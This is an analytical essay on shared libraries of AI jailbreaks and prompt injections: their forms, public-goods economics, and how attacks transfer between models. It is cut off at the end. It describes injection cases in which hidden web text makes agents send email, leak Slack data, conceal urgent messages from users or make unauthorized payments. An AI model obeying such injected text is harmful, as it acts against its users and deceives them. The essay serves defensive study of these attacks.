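# Open shared libraries of AI attack behaviors: do they help defenders or attackers?

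## What a library of attack behaviors contains

A library of AI attack behaviors is a maintained collection of ways to make an AI system do what its developer or owner forbids. Many organizations can read it and add to it. Researchers and companies began building such collections around 2020, modeling them on the catalogs that computer-security teams already kept of attacks on ordinary software. Some hold general descriptions of methods. Others hold hundreds of thousands of the exact texts that people have typed into chatbots, or programs that send those texts to a model and score the replies. An entry may record only the forbidden act, such as writing a phishing email, without explaining how to get a model to do it.

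Supporters regard such a library as a public good, since one defender's discovery can protect all the others. That view depends on four claims: recorded attacks help defenders who did not find them, publication helps defenders more than attackers, defenders share too little on their own, and a community can run a library that its members contribute to and trust. How plausible each claim is depends a good deal on what the library contains, since publishing a script that carries out an attack is very different from publishing a paragraph that describes the method.

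### Misuse, jailbreaks and injections

AI misuse means using an AI system for a harmful purpose, such as having a chatbot write fraudulent letters that impersonate a bank. Developers train their models to refuse many such requests. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get the model to comply anyway, for instance by claiming that the letter is a prop for a play.

Prompt injection works differently. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of these attacks, write what a model reads as a triple ⟨s, u, d⟩. Here s is the system prompt, in which the owner of an application sets its rules, u is the user's message, and d is data such as web pages, files and the output of tools. The model ought to obey s and u and treat d as mere material. But all of it arrives as one stream of text, and widely used models do not reliably separate instructions from data. A prompt injection is attacker's text,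 x, that makes the model set aside its instructions. It is direct when x sits in the user's message: a visitor to a shop's website types something that gets the support bot to recommend a competitor. It is indirect when x sits in the data: someone asks for a summary of a web page, and a line in the page sets the model to another task. The attacker wants the x that makes

Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True]

as large as possible, where R is the model's response, O is the attacker's objective, and JUDGE is a yes-or-no test of whether R achieves O against the rules.

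Jailbreaks and injections overlap, and people often use the terms interchangeably. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its target, the model's safety training, and an injection by its mechanism, overriding the model's instructions. Tricking a translation tool into writing code is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the owner's rule. If a model has no system prompt, there are no instructions to override, so a prompt sent to it may be a jailbreak but not an injection.

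An AI agent is a model that acts through tools. MITRE's *February 2026* (2026), a digest from the US nonprofit research organization, describes OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that clears its user's inbox, sends email and checks in for flights. An injection can make an agent take foolish actions as well as write foolish text. Defenders look for such weaknesses by red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent. In 2020, for example, Microsoft's red team queried an internal model often enough to build a copy, found inputs that the copy mishandled, and used them to make the original approve cloud resources it should have denied.

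Injections are fairly common on the open web. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 of them, and a Google measurement of a 32% rise in malicious ones between November 2025 and February 2026. In an invented but ordinary example, a purchasing department uses an assistant that can browse the web and send email. An employee asks it to summarize a supplier's page, which contains an instruction, invisible to human visitors, to email a greeting to an address that the page's author controls. The greeting is harmless, but the same method could be used to send out a confidential contract. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, describes a similar case in which a procurement agent follows instructions in a page's metadata, downloads a file and starts a workflow that no one authorized.

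### Technique entries

A library could record the supplier's page in several forms. The least directly usable is a technique entry, which describes how a kind of attack works but doesn't include text that could carry it out. The main collection of these entries is ATLAS, which MITRE maintains and modeled on ATT&CK, its catalog of attacks on ordinary computer networks. According to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the training site CyberDefenders, MITRE and Microsoft began it in 2020 under another name. Its columns are "tactics", the attacker's goals from reconnaissance to impact, and each column lists the techniques for achieving that goal. Of the 16 tactics, 14 come from ATT&CK. The other two are gaining access to a model, which can mean anything from sending it queries to holding its weights, and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a copy to practice on.

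Each technique has an identifier, a name and a description. It falls under one or more tactics and links to countermeasures. Since version 5.0.0, released in September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025), each technique has also had a maturity grade. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it.

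Any count of ATLAS is soon out of date. Version 5.0.0 had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. Two months later there were 84 techniques, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. The data file MITRE (2026) released on May 27, 2026 has 101 techniques, or about 170 including sub-techniques, and CyberDefenders counted 57 case studies in that release. MITRE now publishes monthly, and Damianakis and Psounis already cite a release numbered 2026.08. An August page from EC-Council, which certifies security staff, still gives the May totals, including 35 countermeasures, up from 26 in version 5.0.0.

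Much of the growth concerns agents. Zenity's researchers helped MITRE add 14 agent techniques in the autumn of 2025 and contributed to five more in the first update of 2026. Those five are harvesting passwords and keys through the tools an agent can reach, planting false data where an agent will read it, destroying files through an agent's tools, building web pages that lure an agent into a harmful click, and hiding an attacker's commands in traffic to an AI service. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, then reported more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a project with 16 organizations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. The project also built new forms for outsiders to propose techniques, countermeasures and case studies. ATT&CK has begun to cover attacks involving agents too. Its October 2026 version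 added prompt injection and data theft through AI agents, as 三村 (2026) reported for a Japanese trade site in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*.

OWASP, a volunteer-led foundation for software security, publishes a shorter list, the Top 10 for applications built on language models. Prompt injection has ranked first in every edition since 2023. Volunteer working groups draft the ten entries, each of which has a description, examples, sketches of attack scenarios and advice on prevention. A Creative Commons license lets anyone adapt the text if they share the result on the same terms. A companion guide from February 2025 covers threats to agents, and OWASP added two more threats to it that December.

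Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 schemes for classifying these attacks. They found that ATLAS, the OWASP lists and the taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, each use a different criterion and share little beyond the distinction between direct and indirect injection. NIST is still working on a common vocabulary, and the draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) is open for comment until December 18, 2026.

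In the supplier's page example, a technique entry would explain that content an assistant reads can contain instructions to it, and would list countermeasures such as asking the user before sending any email. A purchasing manager could check the assistant against the entry in an afternoon. An attacker would learn that this kind of attack is possible, but would still have to write the text and find a place to put it.

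### Harmful requests and tasks

Other collections record only what a model must not do, which is O in the formula above, and leave out the method. HarmBench, which the Center for AI Safety and university researchers released in 2024, has 510 "behaviors". Each is a short statement of a harmful request with an identifier and a category, and some come with a text or image. Its MIT license allows nearly any reuse. The researchers wrote and selected the requests themselves, so the set does not grow through outside submissions as ATLAS does.

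AgentHarm does the same for agents. Gray Swan AI, a security company, and the UK's AI Security Institute published it in 2024 with 110 harmful tasks, or 440 counting variants, across 11 categories such as fraud and harassment. An agent task needs more fields than a chatbot request, including simulated tools for the agent to call. It also needs a rubric for grading how far the agent got, because an agent can agree to a task and then fail to complete it. AgentHarm keeps some tasks private so that developers cannot train against them.

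The wording of these entries affects test results. In *SoK*, another survey, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) used an automated judge from HarmBench to score model outputs, and found that it could judge the same output differently depending on how the request was described to it. A vague entry therefore makes test results noisier, whatever the attack.

An entry of this kind for the supplier's page would read roughly "sends an email that the user did not ask for to an outside address", and would include the mail tool and a rule for deciding whether the behavior occurred. It would not mention web pages or hidden text. Testers and attackers would both have to supply their own attack, and an attacker presumably already knew what they wanted the attack to achieve.

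### Working attack text

Collections of the exact prompts that succeeded against some system, the x in the formula, are much larger. JailbreakBench, built by a group of university researchers, is one of the more careful ones. Alongside 100 forbidden requests and 100 harmless ones on similar themes, it stores records called artifacts. These contain, for each request, the prompt an attack produced, the target model's reply, the number of queries the attack took and a verdict on whether it worked. Researchers who want to add a new attack to the public leaderboard submit these files with it.

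Bulk collections are put together more loosely. Hong and colleagues compiled JailbreakDB from 48 sources. It contains 445,752 pairs of system and user prompts meant as jailbreaks, plus 1,094,122 benign prompts that filter developers can use to measure false alarms. The Tensor Trust dataset contains well over 100,000 attacks from an online game in which players wrote prompts to guard their own accounts and attacks to break into other players' accounts.

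Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets of prompt injections into PICorpus, under the MIT license. They collected 868,374 records and removed 48.8% as exact duplicates, which left 444,498 distinct attack instructions. About 94% of those came from public competitions. Two of the competitions had labeled their submissions, and only 4,381 of their 196,196 distinct attempts, or 2.2%, had succeeded. A large corpus of attack text consists mostly of failed attacks, so its size is a poor guide to how useful it could be to attackers or defenders.

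A PICorpus record has ten fields, including the dataset it came from, whether a person or a program wrote the attack, whether the attack is direct or indirect, the setting, and the source's own label for the technique. Where the wording allows, the record also splits the text into a reusable template and the request inserted into it. For the supplier's page, the template would be the sentences that made the assistant obey, with a blank where the greeting had been. A defender can fill the blank with hundreds of other requests to see which ones a filter catches, and an attacker can use the same template with a single request.

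### Runnable tests

A runnable test combines attack text with code that delivers it and checks the result. Two general tools dominate this category. Both are free to use and modify, and both accept code from outside contributors, which the maintainers review on GitHub. NVIDIA maintains garak, a scanner that sends families of attack text ("probes") to a model and runs "detectors" on the replies. Microsoft's AI red team maintains PyRIT, which is more like a set of separate components. One component rewrites a prompt, perhaps into another language or an encoding, another sends it, and a third scores the reply.

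AgentDojo, from researchers at ETH Zurich and the startup Invariant Labs, tests agents in a simulated office, bank, travel agency and team chat. It has 97 ordinary user tasks and 629 security tests, which plant an injection somewhere in the data an agent reads while doing one of those tasks. Damianakis and Psounis, who list it as MIT-licensed, could extract only 46 distinct attack instructions from it. Nearly all of AgentDojo is the test environment, which includes the fake mailboxes, the tools, and the check on whether the attacker achieved their goal.

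What a result means depends on the test setup. Hong and colleagues describe every test as a tuple ⟨M, A, D, S, J⟩ of model, attack, defense, dataset and judge, each with its own settings, and treat two results as directly comparable only if all five match. They ran 1,662 combinations of model, attack and defense and found that a low success rate sometimes meant only that the model had failed to understand the disguised request. An entry that records only the attack text and a success rate is hard to interpret a year later.

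Cunningham and Dotter of MITRE describe playbooks that act out an attack, beginning with prompt injection against a company chatbot, and plan to release the code publicly.

A test built from the supplier's page would set up a dummy website and mailbox, have the assistant summarize the page, and check the outbox for a message to the wrong address. The purchasing department could rerun it after every update to the assistant without any expertise in injection. An attacker with access to a similar assistant could just as easily use the test to tune an injection before using it.

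### Incident records

An incident record describes something that happened to a particular system at a particular time. Its place on the scale of usability varies, since it may be anything from a news summary to a step-by-step account of a whole attack. The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, contains summaries. Anyone can submit a report, usually a press article, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. Each incident has a date, a description, and the alleged developer, deployer and harmed or nearly harmed parties. Most of the database's well over a thousand incidents, such as faulty recommendations and deepfake scams, involve no attack on an AI system.

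AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, comes from another nonprofit, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, and records weaknesses more than events. Each entry identifies the affected model or dataset, describes the problem, classifies it under security, ethics or performance, and cites the evidence.

ATLAS case studies are the most useful of the three to defenders, because each one lists the attacker's techniques in order. MITRE has also become faster at recording attacks. In August 2024, researchers at the security firm PromptArmor showed that a prompt injection could pull data out of private channels through Slack's AI assistant, but the ATLAS case study dates from November 2025. When researchers at another firm, HiddenLayer, took control of OpenClaw by prompt injection on February 3, 2026, MITRE created the case study three days later. MITRE also investigated other OpenClaw incidents that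 the security community had reported and matched them to techniques and countermeasures.

Incident records also preserve how the attack text reached the model or stayed out of human sight, which corpora of attack text tend to drop. Damianakis and Psounis reviewed thirteen disclosed injection incidents and noticed that much of the ingenuity lay in this delivery. The record for the supplier's page would include the date, the product, who noticed the stray greeting, and that the text was invisible to visitors. Another company with the same product could search its own outbox for messages to that address.

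### Benchmarks, bug bounties and private feeds

Several of the collections above are also benchmarks, and the two purposes conflict. A benchmark's contents need to stay fixed, and preferably out of the training data, so that systems can be compared, while a library needs frequent changes to keep up with attackers. JailbreakBench handles this by fixing its list of requests while adding to its collection of artifacts.

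In a bug bounty, a company pays people who report flaws in its own products. Others learn of a flaw only if someone publishes it. In 2026, researchers showed how to steal credentials through three coding assistants. They filed reports with Anthropic and GitHub through HackerOne, a bounty platform, and also published a write-up, which a library can use to make an entry. A private threat feed sends new information about attackers to paying subscribers or members of a sector's sharing body. It can include details that nobody would post on the open web, but it doesn't help organizations that haven't joined.

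### Four meanings of "open"

Nearly all of these projects call themselves open, but they mean different things by it. A library can be free to read, free to reuse, open to contributions or openly governed. Datasets that anyone can download cannot always be lawfully redistributed, so Damianakis and Psounis kept only those under the MIT license when they built PICorpus. AgentHarm is free to download, but an added clause in its license restricts use to making AI systems safer and more secure. HarmBench is free to reuse but has no standing process for outsiders to add entries. Anyone may propose an entry to ATLAS, though MITRE decides what to include. The ATLAS data are in a public repository, but Ecosyste.ms' *mitre-atlas/atlas-data* classifies the license only as "other".

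## In what sense such a library is a public good

Only one of the four meanings of "open", free reading, matters for calling a library a public good. Economists use the term for goods with two properties, regardless of who pays for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* traces non-rivalry to Paul Samuelson, who in 1954 described goods that one person can use without leaving less for others. Richard Musgrave added non-excludability in 1959, which means that nobody can keep other people from using the good. A grain of rice is rival because only one person can eat it. A streetlight is non-excludable because the person who paid for it can't stop the neighbors from using its light.

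The two properties together give four kinds of good, and there are collections of attacks of every kind.

| | Use leaves less for others | Use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **The owner can keep outsiders out** | Private good: a vendor's private collection | Club good: a members-only threat feed |
| **Nobody can keep outsiders out** | Common-pool resource: a shared set of unused test attacks | Public good: an open library |

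Strictly speaking, the vendor's collection is a club good with one member, since copying text doesn't use it up. It behaves like a private good because the vendor is selling a filter that stops attacks other filters miss, and every competitor who reads the collection reduces that advantage.

Each developer who trains on the test attacks makes them slightly less useful to everyone who wants to compare models. With fish stocks, too, each catch leaves less for others, and Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage such resources. Even an open library has one such resource, its reviewers' time, because anyone may submit and a flood of poor entries uses that time up.

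Whether something is a public good can change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that radio broadcasts were a public good until digital technology let broadcasters exclude people who hadn't paid. Attack text mostly goes the other way, from restricted to public. If one member leaks a members-only feed, it becomes public and nobody can make it secret again. A restrictive license like AgentHarm's excludes only people who respect licenses.

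### Attackers read it too

In textbooks, non-excludability is mainly a funding problem, because people who don't pay benefit anyway. With a library of attacks it is also a safety problem, because nobody can keep attackers out. Publishing the library can therefore produce both a public good and a public harm.

Economists have two standards for judging a measure that helps some people and hurts others. A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Publishing an attack fails that test if even one company can't repair its system before attackers use the entry. A Hicks-Kaldor improvement requires only that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Many entries might meet the second standard, but the companies they expose receive no compensation from the library and can't opt out.

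Researchers who publish attacks know that doing so can help both defenders and attackers. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (2026), on attacks that a program learns by trial and error, calls open study of attacks "a prerequisite for building more robust defences", but omits the prompts that worked. *David vs. Goliath* (2026), on using one AI agent to jailbreak another, releases full transcripts for models whose weights anyone can download, but withholds the text that worked against live commercial systems. The team also planned to release its code, which a determined reader could presumably use to produce similar text, so withholding the text makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it. Both papers state what the researchers intended, but neither measures whether defenders or attackers gained more.

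### How individual efforts add up

How much a library protects its readers depends on how the efforts of separate defenders combine. Economists had traditionally added up everyone's contributions to a public good, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets only as much as its least active member provides. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest single contribution counts, as when one person's success wins a prize for everyone.

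Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three rules to computer systems. Two agents put in efforts x₁ and x₂, and agent i receives

P(F(x₁, x₂))·vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

where P is the probability that the system works, vᵢ is what a working system is worth to agent i, and cᵢ is the cost of a unit of effort. F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the two efforts.

When reliability depends on the sum of efforts, each of the two agents has a total beyond which more effort isn't worthwhile. The agent with the higher ratio of value to cost wants the higher total and supplies all of it, while the other does nothing. The best-shot rule leads to the same outcome in this model. Under the weakest-link rule, any effort beyond the other agent's is wasted, so the two match each other at a level no higher than the one that suits the agent with the lower ratio. A larger group is more likely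 to include both someone very capable and someone very careless, so Varian concludes that adding agents makes a system more reliable when efforts sum and less reliable when reliability depends on the weakest link.

Hirshleifer expected groups to fall furthest short of the ideal under best shot and least short under weakest link, where anyone who contributes too little also reduces their own protection. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this ordering in experiments where players moved in turn. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) treats both rules as extremes, with milder versions in between.

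Finding a particular attack is close to a "best shot" good, where the benefit depends on the most successful effort. Once one team knows that instructions on a supplier's web page can control a purchasing assistant, a second discovery adds little beyond confirmation. Looking for attacks in general is closer to a sum of everyone's efforts, since different teams look in different places. *The Economics of Information Security* suggests the same for vulnerability testing. Writing up attacks follows the same pattern, since one clear entry per attack is enough, but the library improves as it gains different entries.

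That improvement isn't a simple sum, however. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, measured what each kind of jailbreak contributes when a developer uses it to make a model safer. If v(S) is the safety reached with a set of attacks S, then adding attack a contributes

v(S ∪ {a}) − v(S)

which depends on what S already contains. Two attacks that expose the same weakness are partly redundant, while two modest ones that expose different weaknesses can be worth more together. In one test with a small Llama model, Zhou and colleagues also used each kind of attack alone, and compared its value for defense with its success against the undefended model. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.215, where 1 would mean the same order. Role-play prompts had never broken the undefended model, yet they came second in defensive value, and the most successful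 kind of attack came seventh. With ten kinds of attack, one model and one defense, the exact figure means little, but a library clearly can't judge contributions by counting them or by asking how often they succeed.

Which rule applies to a repair depends on who makes it. If a company adds a confirmation step before its assistant sends email, it mostly protects itself, so the repair is a private good. If several companies' agents read one another's messages, an attacker can get in through any company that hasn't acted, and the weakest-link rule applies. If the companies all rent the same model and its developer fixes the flaw, that one repair protects them all, so the best-shot rule applies. An open library can spread a discovery with very little effort, but under the weakest-link rule it helps only if the slowest company reads the entry and acts on it.

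Varian also sketches the case where someone is trying to break the system. Let c be the defender's cost of effort, v the value of a working system, d the attacker's cost of effort, and w the attacker's gain from a failure. If c/v is below d/w, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter attacks. If c/v is above d/w, the defender has to make the maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking. Publishing an attack lowers both c and d, so its effect depends on which ratio falls further. The sketch is only a rough guide, because with the kind of function P that Varian uses elsewhere, an attacker would do best to attack at full strength or not at all, and the exact equilibrium doesn't hold.

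### Ten firms and one entry

Suppose ten firms use similar AI assistants and one of them discovers an attack. A library entry describing the attack would be worth 1 to each firm, but writing it would cost the firm that found it 4 in staff time and legal review. That firm would lose 3 overall (1 − 4 = −3), while the group as a whole would gain 6 (10 − 4 = 6). If the firm considers only its own accounts, it won't write the entry, and the group will miss out on that gain.

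Now suppose that each firm has made a different discovery. If all ten write entries, each gains 10 and loses 4, which leaves 6. But a firm that keeps quiet while the other nine write gets 9. Whatever the others do, a firm does better by 3 if it keeps quiet, because writing its own entry brings it 1 and takes 4. This is a ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma, so all ten keep quiet and get nothing, though all would prefer that everybody write.

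People in laboratory experiments contribute more than that. Typically, ten students receive €10 each and decide privately how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Everyone leaves with €20 if all give everything and with €10 if nobody gives, but a student who gives nothing while the other nine give everything leaves with €28. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contributions are usually between 40% and 60% of the maximum. They decline over repeated rounds, though never to zero, and rise when the players can talk face to face. One likely reason is that many people will give as long as others do. Companies may be less willing to share than students, but the ten firms would probably share more than the arithmetic suggests.

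A subsidy of more than 3 would change the author's decision. If the other nine firms paid 3.50 between them, or about 0.39 each, the author would gain a net 0.50 and each of the others a net 0.61. But each of the nine would rather the other eight paid. A government or foundation could pay instead, but it would have to find out what the entry is worth, and firms that expect a bill have a reason to understate that. A flat payment per entry would also attract duplicates.

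A membership rule, which lets only firms that write an entry read the others, works without money. With k members, each contributing a different entry, every member gets k − 4. Ten members get 6 each, five get 1 each, and three would lose 1 each, so a firm gains from joining only if it expects at least four others to join. The rule also turns the library into a club good, which is wasteful because it shuts out small firms with nothing to contribute. Such a firm would gain 10 from reading all ten entries, without making anyone worse off. If its agents exchange messages with the members' agents, its ignorance can hurt them too.

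Another option is to keep the library open and give contributors a private benefit. The economist Mancur Olson argued that large organizations that can't compel people to join need such benefits to attract members. Dues that shipowners paid in port often funded British lighthouses, which any passing ship could use. A library could offer contributors public credit or earlier notice of new entries. For the ten firms, the benefit would have to be worth more than 3.

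One large beneficiary can make all of this unnecessary. Suppose one of the ten supplies the assistants to the others and would gain 5 from the entry. It writes the entry for 4 and comes out 1 ahead, the other nine gain 1 each for free, and the group is 10 better off. This is Varian's result that when efforts sum, the agent with the highest ratio of value to cost does all the work. But the supplier still wouldn't write an entry that cost 6, although the group would be 8 better off with it. The entry may also cost more than it needs to. If a smaller firm could write it for 2, it still wouldn't, since it would gain only 1, and the supplier would spend 4 instead.

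These sums do not account for attackers. If the entry led to attacks that cost the ten firms more than 6 in total, the group would be better off if the original author did not share it.

### Two models of sharing between firms

In the example, sharing costs the author something. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, made it free and still found that firms wouldn't do it. Each of their two firms loses a fixed amount Lᵢ if someone breaches its systems. Firm i spends xᵢ on security, and passes on a fraction θᵢ of what it learns. Its risk depends on its own spending and on what it receives from firm j, so it chooses xᵢ to minimize

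Pᵢ(xᵢ, θⱼxⱼ)·Lᵢ + xᵢ

that is, its expected loss plus its spending. Neither firm profits from a breach at the other.

In the simplest case, a dollar's worth of received information protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose each of two firms would spend $10 on its own, and each passes on half of what it learns to the other. Each then spends x = 10 − x/2, or about $6.67, and receives information worth about $3.33, so both are as secure as before for two-thirds of the money.

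In the general version of the model, sharing never raises a firm's spending and always lowers its total expected cost, but it can make the firm more or less secure. In one of Gordon and colleagues' examples, a firm facing a loss of 100 cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 once its partner shares. Its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%, but its total expected cost still falls by about 0.13. People who judge a library by the number of successful attacks could therefore see no improvement even if it saves its users money.

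If the two firms can also choose how much to share, both share nothing. The more firm 1 shares, the less firm 2 spends, leaving it with less to share in return. Even when an outside body enforces sharing, spending stays too low because each firm ignores how its spending benefits the other. To fix this, Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each firm for its partner's actual losses, minus a fixed rebate equal to the losses the partner could expect if both firms behaved ideally. If they did, the charges and rebates would balance out on average. The organizer would need to know every firm's losses and how spending reduces them, which a volunteer-run library is very unlikely to learn.

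Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a more hopeful result by bringing in customers. Their two firms sell competing products. They first choose how much to invest in security, t, and how much to share, s, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then they set prices. These choices shift the demand for firm i's product by

Bᵢ = tᵢ − k·tⱼ + d·tⱼsⱼ − gᵢ(sᵢ, sⱼ)

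A firm's own investment attracts customers, and its rival's investment draws some away at rate k. The term with d is the extra confidence customers have in firm i because its rival shares knowledge with it. The last term, g, is the business a firm loses if word of its breaches leaks out. Gal-Or and Ghose had a real dispute in mind. In 2003 the British firm NGSS broke with CERT, a US center for reporting security flaws, and accused it of passing NGSS's findings to potential competitors.

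If d is negative, neither firm shares anything. If d is positive and k isn't too large, more sharing or investment by one firm leads the other to do more of both. Sharing strengthens the rival's demand, so the rival raises its price and the sharer can then charge more too. The incentive to share is stronger for larger firms and in more competitive markets, where a price war would hurt most. But the firms still share less than would be best for society, because each ignores part of the benefit to its rival and to customers. An association that coordinated their sharing would bring it closer to that level, provided its members didn't use the meetings to fix prices.

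When its partner shares more, a firm spends less on security in Gordon and colleagues' model but more in Gal-Or and Ghose's. Gal-Or and Ghose attribute the difference to their assumption that customers notice and reward security. When they let shared information lower a rival's cost per unit sold, so that the rival can undercut the sharer, the incentive to share weakens and their predictions move closer to Gordon and colleagues'.

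Both situations probably occur among users of attack libraries. A bank that reports an attack on its chatbot can't expect its customers to read the entry, so the bank is closer to the firms in Gordon and colleagues' model. A security vendor is closer to the firms in Gal-Or and Ghose's, since publishing a discovery advertises its skill. That would help explain why Zenity contributed so many agent techniques to ATLAS.

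Neither model includes attackers who read what the firms share. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, a firm loses customers when information leaks, but the leak doesn't cause new attacks. More broadly, *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (Collins, Xu and Brown, 2024) examined 80 technical papers that apply game theory to security and observed that such approaches are hardly used in practice, which is another reason for caution. The finding that defenders share too little still holds under different assumptions, and *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing*, Laube and Böhme's survey of this research, describes it as a common outcome. But we can't work out from the equations how large the shortfall is among real companies.

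### Four premises that could each be false

The argument for an open library of AI attack behaviors needs all of the following premises.

1. Recorded attacks help defenders who did not find them. This is false if attacks seldom work on any system except the one where someone found them, or if they stop working before other defenders can use the record.

2. Publication helps defenders more than attackers. It might instead give attackers methods they would not have found, at a time when most defenders are slow to make repairs. The premise could also hold for technique entries and fail for working attack text.

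3. Defenders left to themselves share too little. Large developers may gain enough from publishing to cover the cost, and vendors may publish for the advertising. "Too little" also presupposes that more publication would do good on balance, so this premise can't be true of entries that help attackers more.

4. A community can run a library that its members contribute to and trust. Reviewers may run out of time, members may keep their best discoveries to themselves, and companies may refuse to act on entries from strangers. A library might still be worth having in that case, but a government or a company would have to run it.

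## How recorded attacks help defenders, and how long the help lasts

The first premise is that a recorded attack helps defenders who did not find it. Suppose the purchasing department reports the supplier's page to a library, and the IT staff at a hospital that uses a different assistant read the entry. They could use it in five ways, which require different kinds of entry.

The quickest check is to reproduce the attack on the hospital's own assistant. The staff can do this with working attack text, and more easily with a runnable test. If they have only a technique entry, they must write their own attack, and if it fails they won't know whether the assistant is safe or the attack was badly written.

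Repairing the assistant requires less detail about the attack. A technique entry describes the method, which is enough for staff to add a rule that the user must approve every email to a new address. An incident record adds where the attack text entered. The exact wording can even mislead staff if they respond by blocking those words.

After the repair, the staff can add the attack to the tests they run before each release. Programmers call this a regression test, and it is meant to catch an old fault that has come back. The test needs the attack text, a description of the setup and a rule for passing.

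The entry can also serve as training data. A developer can use it to train the model itself to ignore injections. A hospital is more likely to install a filter (also called a detector or classifier), usually a small model that reads incoming text and blocks whatever resembles an attack. Training the filter requires both working attack text and harmless text. Without the harmless text, it will block ordinary messages.

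Finally, the hospital has to decide which risks to spend money on first. Incident records and the maturity grades in ATLAS help with that because, unlike attack text alone, they show which attacks have worked outside the laboratory.

### Transfer between models

Recorded attacks are worth replaying only if they work on systems other than the one where they were found. This is called transfer, and the best data on it come from public competitions run by Gray Swan AI, which co-published AgentHarm. Contestants attack simulated agents without knowing which model runs each one, and win money for making an agent break its rules.

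*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the competition of March and April 2025, in which contestants could attack an agent through its chat window or through the data it read (indirect injection). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor held in late 2025 that allowed only indirect injection. In most of its scenarios, the attack also had to stay hidden. For example, an attack on an email-sorting agent had to make it mark an urgent message as read and then leave that message out of its summary to the user.

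| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | more than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

After the spring competition, the organizers replayed successful attacks on models other than the ones they had beaten. Zou (2025) reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the results, that 15% to 50% of these attacks worked. Attacks that beat a robust model usually beat weaker ones too. Models from the same developer tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks, and the weakest models were vulnerable to attacks from almost any source. The organizers also ran 4,700 selected attacks against 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attack per behavior, the models produced 20% to 60% of the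 forbidden behaviors. With ten, most models produced nearly all of them.

Some of these attacks were templates with a blank for the harmful task. One template worked for 58% of the behaviors on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B, which are made by different companies.

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two more. The share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. These figures include attacks that had already broken the same model, so they somewhat overstate transfer. Transfer depended heavily on which model an attack had first broken. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models.

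A hospital with a weak model can therefore learn a lot from attacks on strong models, but the developer of a strong model gains little by replaying attacks on weak ones. This is awkward for an open library, because the companies that least need attack text from others are the ones whose own text would be most useful to share.

Chance also affects these figures. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the attacks, many failed on the same model they had originally worked on, though those against the Claude and GPT models still worked at least half the time. An attack that works on 50% of tries against its original model and 44% against another has lost very little in transfer. However, contestants who had beaten one model could adapt the same attack to the next, which probably inflated the rates. They could also read the agent's whole conversation before writing the injection, which few real attackers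 can do.

A test with a more demanding goal found much less transfer. *APort Vault* (2026) reports on attacks against agents that handle payments. Each attack was replayed on 14 models and counted as a success only if it produced a payment the rules did not permit. At the middle levels of difficulty, ten single-turn attacks succeeded, each against only one model. Another 73 multi-turn attacks beat at least one model. Of these, 33 beat one, 28 beat two, and none beat more than five. On average, a multi-turn attack that beat at least one model also beat about 6% of the other 13. Attacks transferred far more readily when they only had to get the agent to request such a payment.

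The transfer rate seems to depend as much on what the attacker wants as on the models. Attacks that persuade an agent to say or attempt something it shouldn't transfer fairly well, while attacks that aim to complete a payment need several steps, each of which can fail in a different way. *APort Vault* concludes that a company could probably escape a known attack by changing models, but would gain no general protection. A successful replay shows the hospital a real weakness, but the hospital can conclude very little from a failed one.

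### From one example to a whole class of attacks

An attack text that fails on the hospital's assistant may still help a filter recognize similar attacks. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how few examples this takes. They proposed watching for new jailbreaks and quickly blocking each class, instead of looking for a defense that resists every attack.

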